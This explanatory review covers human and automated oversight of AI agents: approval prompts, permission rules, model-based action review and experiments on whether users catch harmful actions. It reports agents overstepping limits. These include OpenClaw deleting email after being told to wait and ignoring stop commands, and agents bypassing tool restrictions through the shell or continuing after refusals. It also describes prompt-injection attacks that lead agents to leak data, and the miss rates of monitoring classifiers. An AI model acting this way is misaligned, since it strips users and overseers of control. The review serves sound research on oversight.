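Another approach is to have software examine each decision before a person does. In *A Framework for Assessing AI Agent Decisions and Outcomes in AutoML Pipelines*, Du, Ahlawat and colleagues (2026) reviewed 23 agent-based AutoML systems and found that none of the developers had systematically measured the quality of individual decisions separately from the final model's performance. They then built an "evaluation agent" that reads another agent's log, scores each decision for appropriateness, consistency, completeness, efficiency and risk, and flags those that score poorly.

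Du and colleagues tested it by planting faults in 15 of the 25 decisions for each of five datasets, or 75 of 125 decisions in total. The faults included shuffling data that should stay in time order, using the target to construct a feature, and choosing a deep-learning model for a very small dataset.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty decisions | 68 | 7 | 75 |
| Correct decisions | 5 | 45 | 50 |
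| Total | 73 | 52 | 125 |

The checker caught 91% of the faults (its recall), and 93% of the decisions it flagged were faulty (its precision). It wrongly flagged 5 of the 50 correct decisions, a false alarm rate of 10%. The 91% is a proper catch rate, but it measures software, since no human reviewers took part.

The test contained so many planted errors that the checker's precision would not carry over to ordinary use. If 50 of 1,000 decisions were wrong, the same checker would flag about 45 of them and 95 correct ones, so only about a third of its warnings would be right. This would still greatly reduce the reviewer's work, from 1,000 decisions to 140. But the reviewer would have to judge those 140 correctly, and would get no warning about the other five errors.

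The planted faults were also the kind that leave traces in a log. The checker consistently detected data leakage that was visible in the log, for example when the agent had rescaled the data before splitting them. The seven faults it missed were borderline cases whose descriptions contained no recognisable bad practice. Three were subtle mistakes in encoding categories in a table of German credit applicants. A column such as the closing code would be similarly hard to detect.

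In a separate test, the checker judged whether 60 short passages of reasoning were valid. It was right on 75% of them, compared with 27% for an LLM without the same access to evidence and structured checks. The checker detected only 6 of 12 cases in which the stated reasoning did not match what the agent had done. This matters for a reviewer who relies on the agent's explanation, because a sensible explanation can fail to match the code.

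Software can also run tests that few people would do by hand. Du and colleagues used AutoGluon to build a model of California house prices that fitted the test data well. When they removed 30% of the values at random, the model's typical error rose to almost five times its original level. Ranking models by validation score would not have revealed this weakness.

They also reran parts of their pipelines with 45 alternative decisions, such as a different model or way of preparing the data. The final score changed by 1.6% on average, and the changes ranged from −4.9% to +8.3%. A questionable decision may therefore barely change the score, so a good score is not evidence that a reviewer caught the bad decisions behind it.

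Some results still need review by someone who knows where the data come from. AutoGluon used a table of 1,309 *Titanic* passengers to produce a model that predicted survival with 96.9% accuracy. Du and colleagues report a severe disparity between groups in its predictions. That would be a warning sign in a loan model, but women on the *Titanic* did survive far more often than men. The high accuracy is more suspicious, because a widely used version of this table, with the same number of passengers, has a column for the lifeboat in which each person escaped. If the model used that column, this was another case of target leakage, which tests of accuracy, robustness and fairness would not reveal.

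## How do LLM agents ask for approval, and what do users do in practice?

An AutoML tool pauses at a few fixed screens, but an LLM agent may ask for approval dozens of times in one task. If a user tells an agent to clear the old drafts out of a project folder, for example, it could show a plan and wait, ask before each command, or delete the drafts and then list them. The agent's designers have to make four choices.

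| Design choice | Common options |
|---|---|
| What the user approves | A command, a change to a file, a plan or a finished result |
| When the agent asks | Before each action, at checkpoints or at the end |
| What the user sees | The raw command, an explanation or a preview of the effects |
| What happens to later requests | Ask again, always allow, follow a standing rule, allow anything inside a sandbox, or let a model review them |

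These choices affect which errors the user can see. A plan to "find the old drafts and delete them" is easy to read, but it doesn't specify which files count as old. The command does, but many users cannot read it. A list of the files to be deleted would be easier to judge, but the software would have to work out what the command does before it takes effect. A user who approves only the finished result can see exactly what happened, but may be too late to prevent lasting damage.

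Saved approvals and sandboxes reduce how often the user has to decide. If the user clicks "always allow", the agent can run similar commands later without asking. A sandbox limits which files and network addresses the agent can reach, so the agent can work freely inside it and ask only when it needs to access something outside.

Most products combine several of these methods. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examined 21 agent products as of April 2026. Of these, 15 asked for approval while the agent worked, 16 let users limit what the agent could access, and 14 let users write rules.

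Standing rules reduce interruptions only if users are willing to decide in advance. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports an experiment with people who had no professional software background. One group set rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules.

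### Approving a plan, an action and an answer in Magentic-UI

Magentic-UI is an open-source research prototype from Microsoft whose agents browse the web, run code and handle files. It involves the user before, during and after a task (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, *Magentic-UI*, 2025).

Before starting, the system asks a question if the request is unclear, then drafts a step-by-step plan in plain language. The user can edit the steps, request changes in a message or ask for a new plan. Nothing runs until the user presses "Accept Plan" or types "accept", and the system asks for approval again if it later needs to change the plan. Mozannar and colleagues call this co-planning. The user can still be passive and accept the first draft without reading it.

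During the task, an "action guard" decides which actions need approval. The developers label each type of action by whether it can be undone. Scrolling a page is never irreversible, so the agent does it without asking. Uploading a file is always irreversible, so the user has to approve or reject it. Clicking a button may be irreversible (it could open a menu or place an order), so an LLM judges whether to ask the user. The user can also pause the agent and take over its browser at any time.

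At the end, the system presents its answer and any files it has made. The user can verify them by opening the record of each step, which includes screenshots, or by asking follow-up questions, but does not have to.

Mozannar and colleagues watched 12 people, all with some experience of agents, supervise three tasks at the same time: ordering a pizza, collecting recipes for tuna appetisers, and comparing the cost of annual aquarium passes with day tickets. Seven edited the agent's plans, usually to add their own preferences. One first-time user said they were "quite lenient on the plans" because they did not clearly understand how the system worked.

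Opinions on the action guard depended on the stakes. Participants wanted to approve payments, emails and subscriptions, but six thought adding an item to a shopping cart didn't need approval. Two preferred more approvals than strictly necessary. Four wanted a third option besides approving and rejecting.

When checking the finished work, one participant reviewed the code and every screenshot, while another only glanced at the results. Reviewers can also notice an error and still let it through. One participant saw that the agent had found five of the six recipes and considered that good enough. Another realised that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website for prices, but decided to "just trust it". Mozannar and colleagues did not measure what share of errors participants caught.

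They also tested how much a knowledgeable user could help, using an LLM to simulate the user. On 162 test questions, the system answered 30.3% correctly alone and 51.9% with that user, who had a human-written plan for each question. The system asked the user for help in only 10% of tasks, though the user also supplied the final answer in 18%. The gain came from information the agent lacked, so it does not show that approving the agent's actions would help as much.

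### Prompts for single commands

Coding agents usually ask about much smaller units of work. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) compared six such agents' default rules for reading and editing files. Claude Code's rules are those of its manual mode.

| Agent | Files inside the project | Files elsewhere on the computer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Asks before changing | Asks |
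| Codex CLI | Allows | Asks before reading, refuses changes |
| OpenCode | Allows | Asks |
| Gemini CLI | Asks before changing | Refuses |
| Cursor | Allows | Allows |
| VS Code Copilot | Asks before changing | Refuses |

These rules apply only to the agent's built-in file tools. Agents can also run commands in a shell, the operating system's text interface, where most products check the text of each command against lists of patterns. This is unreliable because different commands can have the same effect. For example, a filter that blocks `rm`, the usual command for deleting files, does not block a Python script that deletes the same files.

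Users can also struggle to tell from the prompt what they are approving. In one example, a user asked Codex to replace a single word in a file. The prompt showed a line of code that checked whether the file existed, replaced the word and searched for the result. It also included an option to turn off approval requests for `sed -i`, a command that edits files in place. The option didn't name a file, so a user who chose it to get past one harmless edit would give up the chance to check later ones. Short commands can be just as hard to judge, since approving `python3 setup.py` runs whatever the script contains.

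Zhong and colleagues built an alternative called YoloFS, which lets the agent run its commands but holds back the changes to the user's files. At the end, the user sees which files the agent added, changed, renamed or deleted, and decides whether to keep the changes. The system still asks in advance about sensitive files, because a leaked password can't be made secret again. In 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects, the agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight, and YoloFS held the changes for the user to decide on in the other three. A list of changed files is easier to judge than a command, but it protects users only if they recognise the harmful entry.

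### What users do with the prompts

Users approve nearly all permission prompts in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an approval rate of 93%, and a newer company post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), gives 97%. Most of the requests were probably harmless, so neither figure shows how closely users read them.

The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Plans may be easier to understand, and rejecting one before work begins wastes little effort. But many of these rejections may reflect users' preferences, as in the Magentic-UI study, so the 39% rate does not measure how often users catch errors.

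Approval rates also leave out the prompts users have switched off. Anthropic found that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking. Many of these rules covered whole programming languages, which is almost the same as allowing everything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all permission prompts.

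Experienced users approve fewer actions one by one but interrupt more often. According to gu-log's *Anthropic Analyzed Millions of Claude Code Sessions* (2026), a summary of a study by Anthropic, new users let Claude run without asking in about 20% of sessions, and users with at least 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Over a similar range of experience, interruptions rose from 5% to 9% of turns. Experienced users may be watching the work as it happens, or they may interrupt more only because they have no other way to object once they turn off the prompts.

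Logs like these cannot show what users were thinking. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Respondents could choose several answers.

| How respondents handle permission requests | Share |
|---|---|
| Read them carefully | 47.7% |
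| Skim them | 33.6% |
| Check which file the request names | 31.8% |
| Focus on the command or title | 25.2% |
| Approve by default | 20.6% |

About 77% of them looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% did so when a request was unexpected. In addition, 62% would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 56% would never let it act with full administrator rights.

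A third of respondents said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after seeing many similar requests. Another complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of working faster. A third interviewee said that, with three hours to deliver a piece of work, they would generate the code, test that it ran and ship it unread.

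These are self-reports from volunteers, recruited partly through professional contacts and online forums, who may overstate their diligence. In the same survey, 70% said they paid close attention to permissions, but fewer than half said they read the requests carefully. Salerno and colleagues also warn against treating repeated approval as a lasting preference. For example, a tool that learned from the interviewee with three hours to spare would stop asking for approval.

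### Reports of damaged files

Zhong and colleagues also collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, dated February 2024 to March 2026. Actual harm was described in 158 reports, a possible attack was demonstrated in 49, and a weakness was pointed out in 83. The researchers assigned each report one or more causes: mistakes by the model (168 reports), failures of the surrounding software (218), and problems with user review (105).

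In 80 reports (28%), the user had let the agent act without asking, often by turning on what programmers call "YOLO mode". In 31 (11%), the approval prompt did not give the user enough information to judge the request. Some reports had both problems.

These percentages do not show how risky either practice is. People rarely file a report when a prompt prevents damage or when an unsupervised agent does its job, and the collection does not include the number of sessions without incident. If most users work with automatic approval, 28% could be a low share.

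A reviewer may need technical knowledge to catch an agent's mistake. In one case, an agent tried to delete a file named "~" and deleted the user's home directory instead, because the shell reads "~" as the home directory unless it is quoted or escaped. A reviewer who didn't know this could read the command carefully, see the name of the unwanted file and approve it.

Review after the fact also has limits. In the reports that mentioned when users noticed the harm, 83% noticed immediately, and the rest found out later or not at all. In those that mentioned recovery, 40% of cases involved some permanent loss.

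### An instruction to ask first is not an enforced stop

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, was using an agent called OpenClaw to sort her email. According to her account, quoted by Willison (2026), she told it to "suggest what you would archive or delete, don't action until I tell you to". The agent began deleting messages anyway. Over three minutes, Yue asked what it was doing and then told it three times to stop, but it continued. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer that hosted it.

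Yue said the failure happened because her inbox was too large for the agent's working memory. When a conversation grows too long, the software replaces older parts with a summary, a process called compaction, and her instruction was lost in it. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she called it a "rookie mistake". The method had worked for weeks on a test inbox, which made her overconfident. That inbox was too small to trigger compaction, so the fault could not have appeared there.

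Yue had asked for a confirmation step, but the software did not contain one, so her instruction worked only if the model retained and followed it. An enforced confirmation step is built into the program that carries out the model's requests. It holds each deletion until the user clicks, even if the model has lost the instruction. Magentic-UI's rule for uploading files works this way.

Her messages telling the agent to stop had the same weakness, since they too relied on the model to obey. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of 695 incidents with AI systems, classes the case as a failed intervention, in which the user recognises the problem but cannot regain control. Afterwards, OpenClaw apologised and saved a rule to get explicit approval in future, but that rule was also an instruction the model had to obey.

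Such failures are not unusual. Among the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, 56 involved agents that did not follow explicit instructions. In 38 of these, the agent ignored an instruction that was still in its working memory. In 28, the instruction had dropped out of working memory, as in Yue's case, and some reports involved both problems.

An enforced stop also has to cover every route to the same result. In 77 reports, agents got around a restriction on their built-in tools by using the shell. Rejecting a single request can leave similar gaps. Salerno and colleagues interviewed a practitioner who had refused several requests from Codex while debugging. The agent stopped asking but continued by another method, and the practitioner could not tell whether this respected the refusals. Salerno and colleagues recommend that tools let users distinguish between rejecting one action and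 ruling out a whole approach.

### Letting a model review the actions

Anthropic introduced auto mode in Claude Code in response to approval fatigue. The agent can read files and edit those inside the project without review. A separate model compares most other actions with the user's request and blocks those that seem dangerous or unauthorised. This model does not receive the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot use them to get an action approved. After a block, the agent usually looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code asks the user to decide.

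In one case from Anthropic's records, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on the same code), and the agent tried to delete branches on the shared server. Auto mode is designed to block this because the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer.

Anthropic tested the system on three sets of actions.

| Test material | Number of actions | Result |
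|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions from employees' sessions | 10,000 | Blocked 0.4% |
| Real cases of overreach | 52 | Missed 17% |
| Artificial attempts to leak data | 1,000 | Missed 5.7% |

The false alarm rate was therefore 0.4%, and the catch rate for real overreach was 83%. The test missed nine of only 52 cases of overreach, so the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. Those cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so the test excludes overreach that nobody noticed.

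If 10 of 10,000 actions were overreach, the model would block about eight of them and miss two. It would also block about 40 harmless actions, but this would do little harm because the agent can try another way without interrupting anyone. The two missed actions matter more, since the user would not be asked about them.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model recognised that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, an agent asked to "clean up" a proposed code change might overwrite the code's shared history. The request concerns the same work but does not authorise that step. A user who saw a clear prompt would at least know whether they had meant to allow it.

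Anthropic says auto mode is not "a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure". It considers auto mode a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise turn off all prompts, but arguably worse for those who check every action carefully.

In August 2026, Anthropic nevertheless made auto mode the default for new sessions on several of its plans. Its evidence included an experiment in which auto mode blocked far more dangerous commands than human testers did. The company still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

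Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety software had flagged for review. A model classified 6.3% of those with manual approval as containing serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than an experiment, because users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work. The percentages cover only flagged sessions, so the share of all sessions with such harm is unknown.

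OpenAI has a similar system for Codex. *Auto-review* describes how the agent works inside a sandbox while a separate reviewer agent takes over approving requests to go beyond it. *Running Codex safely* describes how OpenAI, in its own use of Codex, combines this with standing rules that allow expected network addresses, block unwanted ones and require approval for unfamiliar ones.

OpenAI reports that sessions stop for human approval about 200 times less often with Auto-review than in manual mode. In a March 2026 sample of the company's internal use, Auto-review approved 99.1% of the requests it received. OpenAI presents that figure as a measure of usability. It tests safety separately on partly artificial sets of dangerous actions, because too few such actions occur in its ordinary work.

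## Do people notice a harmful action when asked to approve it?

People who review agents' actions one at a time refuse many of the harmful ones, but far from all. Researchers cannot tell from approval logs how many harmful actions reviewers miss, so they plant harmful requests in experiments. In two such experiments, participants approved between a quarter and two-thirds of the harmful actions they were asked about, depending on what the prompt showed and how the permission system worked. Two further experiments tested whether people notice that an attacker has manipulated their agent, and whether they can protect an agent from manipulative web pages.

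### A harmless-looking request that breaks an instruction

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an external auditor "summary totals only". One supplier's note contains hidden instructions for the agent, an attack known as prompt injection. The agent follows them and copies the individual invoice rows into report.csv. It then asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor.

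This request looks normal because the agent may send files, the auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is ordinary. It breaks the user's instruction only because the agent put invoice rows in the file several steps earlier. Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation. A local violation, such as sending a file to a forbidden recipient, is visible in the request itself, so reading the prompt more carefully helps. But a user would have to open the file or trace its history to discover the invoice rows.

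The researchers tested four approval prompts on 80 unpaid volunteers from social media communities, 20 per prompt. Each participant judged 12 requests, half of them harmful, which gave 960 decisions.

- The plain prompt briefly described the action.
- The detailed prompt added the exact inputs to the tool.
- The full log added the user's original instruction and every earlier step in order of time.
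- The Cumulative Consent Ledger contained the same facts as the full log, but linked the relevant steps and stated their combined consequence.

For the invoices, the ledger's statement showed that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows and was about to send it to the auditor. It did not indicate that this broke the instruction, so participants still had to judge that themselves.

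| | Plain prompt | Exact details | Full log | Stated consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests approved | 66 of 120 (55.0%) | 52 of 120 (43.3%) | 39 of 120 (32.5%) | 29 of 120 (24.2%) |
| Harmless requests refused | 10 of 120 (8.3%) | 12 of 120 (10.0%) | 15 of 120 (12.5%) | 17 of 120 (14.2%) |
| Comprehension score | 57.1% | 67.9% | 76.7% | 81.7% |
| Median time per decision | 16.3 seconds | 23.4 seconds | 38.6 seconds | 33.2 seconds |

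The catch rate rose from 45% with the plain prompt to 76% when the prompt stated the consequence, while the false alarm rate rose from 8% to 14%. Participants therefore did not just become more reluctant to approve requests. But the extra false alarms would matter a great deal if harmful requests were rare. If 10 in 1,000 requests were harmful and the rates stayed the same, stating the consequence would stop about three more harmful requests than the plain prompt, and users would refuse about 58 more harmless ones.

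Most of the improvement came before the final step. The full log showed the user's instruction and the agent's history together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. Some of the gain may have come from seeing the instruction, which a real user would have written and might remember.

The ledger's advantage over the full log is uncertain. After adjusting for differences between participants and scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimated that the ledger reduced approvals of harmful requests by 7.9 percentage points. The 95% interval ran from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase, which includes no effect. Ledger users also decided about five seconds faster, but the interval for that difference almost reached zero. The researchers did not preregister the analysis and describe it as exploratory.

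The ledger did not help with violations that depended on a chain of steps. Participants approved 7 of 30 such requests with the ledger and 7 of 30 with the log. Hossain and colleagues suggest that a single sentence may compress such a chain too much.

In this experiment, the researchers also assumed that the stated consequences were correct. In a separate test, the software that works out these consequences recognised 107 of 120 violations, missed seven and reported too little evidence to judge the other six. Without its record of how earlier steps combined, it recognised only 16 of 80 cumulative violations, compared with 69 before. The researchers have not yet tested whether people notice when a stated consequence is wrong or incomplete. A confident but mistaken statement could reassure a reviewer who would have found the problem in the log.

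### When the prompt describes the overreach

In Yan's experiment, the prompts did describe what the agent was about to do. The 113 participants were US residents who did not work in the software industry, and each received $10. They supervised a simulated assistant for one day as it sorted email, updated a calendar and arranged a trip. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary for these tasks and seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading the user's bank transactions. Participants could recognise overreach by comparing each action with what the user had asked for.

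Yan compared three ways of giving permission. Under per-action approval, participants decided on all 18 actions. Under model review, an LLM had allowed eight necessary actions in advance and left ten for the participant, including all seven cases of overreach. Under advance rules, participants first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. Five necessary actions involved none of these four and ran automatically.

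| | Per-action approval | Model review | Advance rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average number of prompts | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Overreach approved when the participant was asked | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Average time spent, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

Necessary actions were rarely blocked, with 94% going ahead under per-action approval and 97% under model review. But Yan's participants also approved two in five of the actions they should have blocked, although Wang and colleagues say that approval during a task provides a strong security guarantee because every sensitive action needs the user's consent.

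Model review removed harmless prompts, which raised the share of harmful requests from 7 of 18 prompts to 7 of 10. The removal saved effort in this experiment, but participants did not refuse harmful requests more often, and there is no sign that they used the saved effort to judge the remaining prompts better.

After adjustment, advance rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than per-action approval (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than model review, but that difference was not reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

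### Why the advance rules stopped less

Most of the rules were set to "ask", so they rarely settled anything in advance. Together, the 35 people in this group faced 245 cases of overreach.

| Rule | Cases | Went ahead | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 31 | 0 | 31 |
| Allow | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Ask | 199 | 133 | 66 |
| Total | 245 | 148 | 97 |

Users had explicitly approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead. If they had refused prompts as often as the per-action group did, this design would have blocked about 61% of the overreach, roughly the same as per-action approval. It blocked less because they refused prompts less often.

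The most cautious people may have chosen "never" and so received no prompts, leaving a more permissive group to answer them, but this could explain only part of the difference. For spending, 31 of the 35 participants chose "ask", and 19 of them later approved the lounge pass. Even if the other four had been asked and had all refused, 54% of the group would have approved it, compared with 32% of the per-action group. Setting rules may also have made people feel they had already dealt with the risk, but Yan did not test this. Participants reported feeling in control under all three designs.

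Some of the approvals may have been reasonable. The most frequently approved action was an unrequested phone call to the airport to confirm the flight, which 30 of the 34 people in the per-action group allowed. Many users would welcome such a call. Excluding this call raises the group's blocking rate from 60% to 68%. Reviewers often disagree about such cases. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) reports that people who labelled 125 actions by coding agents agreed only moderately on which were risky (0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement).

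Participants also approved actions that they had earlier ruled out. Before the simulated day, Yan asked them whether an assistant should do various things automatically, after asking, or never. In the advance-rules group, participants later received 56 prompts for actions that matched an example they had answered "never" to, and they approved 24. They may have reconsidered when they saw the details, or found it easier to spend $12 on travel insurance because the money was imaginary.

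### Noticing that someone has compromised the agent

Hossain and colleagues and Yan both asked participants to judge requests, whereas users normally want an agent to help them finish some other task. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested 303 people in that situation, without warning them that the study was about attacks. Each participant used an agent for three of nine tasks, all of which contained an attack. In one, the agent secretly added $10 to the travel fare of a company competing with the attacker's. In another, the agent booked a medical appointment and then copied information about the user's recent heart surgery into a flight booking.

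Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether they had noticed anything unusual or questionable, and counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing. Each participant had received one of three warnings.

| Warning | Noticed something unusual |
|---|---|
| A general disclaimer at the start | 8.6% |
| A reminder beside every response | 20.0% |
| An alert that interrupted the user when the output was suspicious | 25.0% |

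The interrupting alert most resembles a confirmation step, since users had to acknowledge it before continuing. Three-quarters of the responses under that alert still reported nothing unusual. Only 17.2% correctly described the attack, compared with 2.7% under the disclaimer.

The alert gave people a reason to check the output, but it helped more where they could do so easily. In a web search task where the agent invented its citations, 50% of people noticed a problem when shown the alert, compared with 9.8% when shown the disclaimer. In an email task where the agent sent out personal information and then deleted the evidence, the figures were 15% and 9.3%.

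Warnings can also reassure people. Participants who saw either of the stronger warnings but missed the attack often said their trust in AI had increased. One said the alert "improved my overall sense of safety". People who considered themselves diligent were also not much better at noticing problems. Under the disclaimer, those who said they often checked AI output noticed problems about as often as those who did not (8.3% and 8.2%).

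These figures measure noticing, which differs from the catch rate because someone might notice a problem and use the result anyway, or refuse an action without being able to say what was wrong. Every task included an attack, so the false alarm rate is unknown. The attacks also varied in seriousness, and one only made the agent write "Universität" instead of "University" in a cover letter. Li and colleagues report group sizes inconsistently, as roughly 100 people per warning in one place and as 183, 60 and 60 in another. The differences between the warnings are therefore less certain than the generally low level of noticing.

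### Overseeing an agent on manipulative pages

A website can also mislead an agent without hidden instructions, through the same dark patterns it uses on people. These designs steer visitors towards choices they might not otherwise make, such as a pre-ticked box to share their data. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built 16 web pages with one dark pattern each. The 22 participants completed eight tasks themselves and watched recordings of Operator, OpenAI's browser agent, for the other eight. Letting a recording play counted as approval, and skipping it counted as disagreement. This was closer to giving people a chance to object than to waiting for them to answer a prompt.

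According to Tang and colleagues' table, participants avoided ten of the 16 dark patterns more often when overseeing the agent than when working alone, four equally often, and two less often. Tang and colleagues nevertheless write that oversight helped in 14 of the 16 tasks. Averaged across the pages, participants avoided the dark patterns 72% of the time alone and 85% with oversight. In *SusBench* (2025), 29 people working without an agent avoided a similar share, 67.5%.

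Much of this success was due to the agent. In an earlier test without an overseer, Operator avoided 11 of the 16 patterns and stopped to ask the user about the other five, so those five are better evidence of what a person adds.

| Dark pattern | Avoided alone | Avoided when overseeing |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful settings already selected | 33.3% | 80.0% |
| Confusingly worded question | 45.5% | 81.8% |
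| Pressure to disclose information | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| Important information disguised | 20.0% | 33.3% |
| Registration that only seems compulsory | 40.0% | 25.0% |
| Average | 32.8% | 54.0% |

Each percentage is based on only about 11 people, so the differences between them are uncertain. On average, though, overseers fell for nearly half of these patterns.

Overseers often avoided a dark pattern without noticing it. Many stopped the agent because it had done something else they disliked, such as accepting terms and conditions without scrolling through them. Overseers reported noticing no manipulation in 66% of the tasks they oversaw, compared with 59% of those they did alone. Several looked only at the product the agent had selected and missed the rest of the page. Stopping the agent for an unrelated reason counted as a success because every page was manipulative, but on an ordinary page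 it might have been a false alarm.

### Harmful requests were unusually common

The four experiments differ in whom they tested and what they counted as success, so their percentages do not form a single scale.

| Experiment | Participants | Share of harmful cases | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues | 80 volunteers from social media communities | 50% of requests | Approval or refusal |
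| Yan | 113 people outside the software industry | 39% of actions | Whether the action went ahead |
| Li and colleagues | 303 online participants, 39% in technical jobs | 100% of tasks | Noticing something unusual |
| Tang and colleagues | 22 people recruited online and by word of mouth | 100% of pages | Avoiding the dark pattern |

Harmful requests were far more common in these experiments than in ordinary use, where nearly all requests are probably harmless, so the catch rates are probably too high. Someone who finds several suspicious requests in a short session has more reason to examine the next one closely than a user who has approved hundreds of harmless ones. Participants in the first two experiments also had little to do besides judge requests, and their sessions lasted only about 20 and 11 minutes.

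The low stakes may have had the opposite effect. Participants could not lose their own money, files or privacy, so some may have approved actions they would refuse at home. The professionals whom Salerno and colleagues studied said they looked more closely when an action could have serious consequences. They also knew their own projects, while the participants in these experiments had to judge unfamiliar scenarios. Such professionals might catch errors that the participants missed, although time pressure would make this harder.

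Field data suggest that participants in Hossain and colleagues' study refused requests more readily than ordinary users do. The participants refused between 8% and 14% of harmless requests, so they would have approved at most 92% of requests even if all of them had been harmless. Anthropic has reported approval rates of 93% and 97% for Claude Code, so its users probably refuse harmless requests at least slightly less often than the participants did. They probably refuse a smaller share of harmful requests too, unless they are better at telling the two apart.

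The bias is probably weaker in Li and colleagues' study. Participants faced an attack in every task, but most did not notice, so they had little reason to become suspicious. Their low detection rates may be closer to those of users absorbed in other work, though not to those of users asked directly whether a particular action should go ahead.

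## Do reviewers catch errors in finished AI work?

People who review finished AI work catch some of its errors, but in most experiments they miss about half or more. They can compare the whole result with what they asked for, which they can't do when approving a single action. But they also have more to check, and the result may not show the step that went wrong. If an agent reports that annual aquarium passes would save a family $150, the figure looks the same whether the agent found the child's ticket price or guessed it.

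### Answers from a web agent

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well people find errors in the work of Magentic-UI, Microsoft's prototype agent. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

In the first study, participants supervised the pizza, recipe and aquarium tasks from Mozannar and colleagues' account of the system. Of the completed attempts, 1 of 9 pizza orders, 5 of 10 recipe lists and 10 of 12 aquarium answers were wrong.

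In six of the twelve aquarium attempts, the agent could not find the youth ticket price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none arrived at the correct saving. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, where residents can get different prices. Only two participants noticed this, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment. Both asked for the resident prices, but the agent did not provide them.

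The wrong pizza order had a different cause. The participant believed the agent's log, which recorded three items added to the cart, but the cart held only two, so reading the log more carefully would not have helped.

The second study tested review alone. Participants received a finished answer to a question, the agent's full trace and one of three summaries that the researchers had made by hand:

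- The flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order.
- The citation summary explained the answer in prose, with links to screenshots.
- The specification listed what a correct answer had to satisfy, marked which requirements the agent had met according to its trace, and listed the agent's assumptions.

| | Flowchart | Citation summary | Specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on wrong answers | 39% | 52% | 65% |
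| Accuracy on correct answers | 92% | 83% | 100% |
| Average time per answer | 6.5 minutes | 6.5 minutes | 8.7 minutes |

The first row shows the catch rate. Each figure in that row is based on at most 24 judgments. Each summary also came with different questions, so the errors paired with the specification may have been easier to catch. Participants using the specification also took about two minutes longer and went back to the full trace more often. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. This explanation was most common with the flowchart, which shows little besides that process.

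For the third study, the researchers built the specification into the trace, so that clicking a requirement led to the evidence for it. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four with this interface and four with the ordinary trace. Half of the answers were wrong. The counts in the first two rows are calculated from the accuracy and average confidence given in the paper.

| | Ordinary trace | New interface |
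|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Overall accuracy | 73% | 77% |
| Average time to catch an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when missing an error (out of 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The catch rate was 54% with each display, and the small rise in accuracy came entirely from two fewer false alarms. Participants caught errors about 40 seconds faster with the new interface, though with so few people this could be chance. They were also more confident in the wrong answers they accepted. The 95% interval for that effect barely excludes zero. If the effect is real, it matters because a confident user has less reason to look again.

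Participants could browse the web freely, and many did the task themselves. Several said they would not put in that much effort in everyday life, so ordinary users may catch fewer than 54% of errors.

### Experts who check an AI's scores

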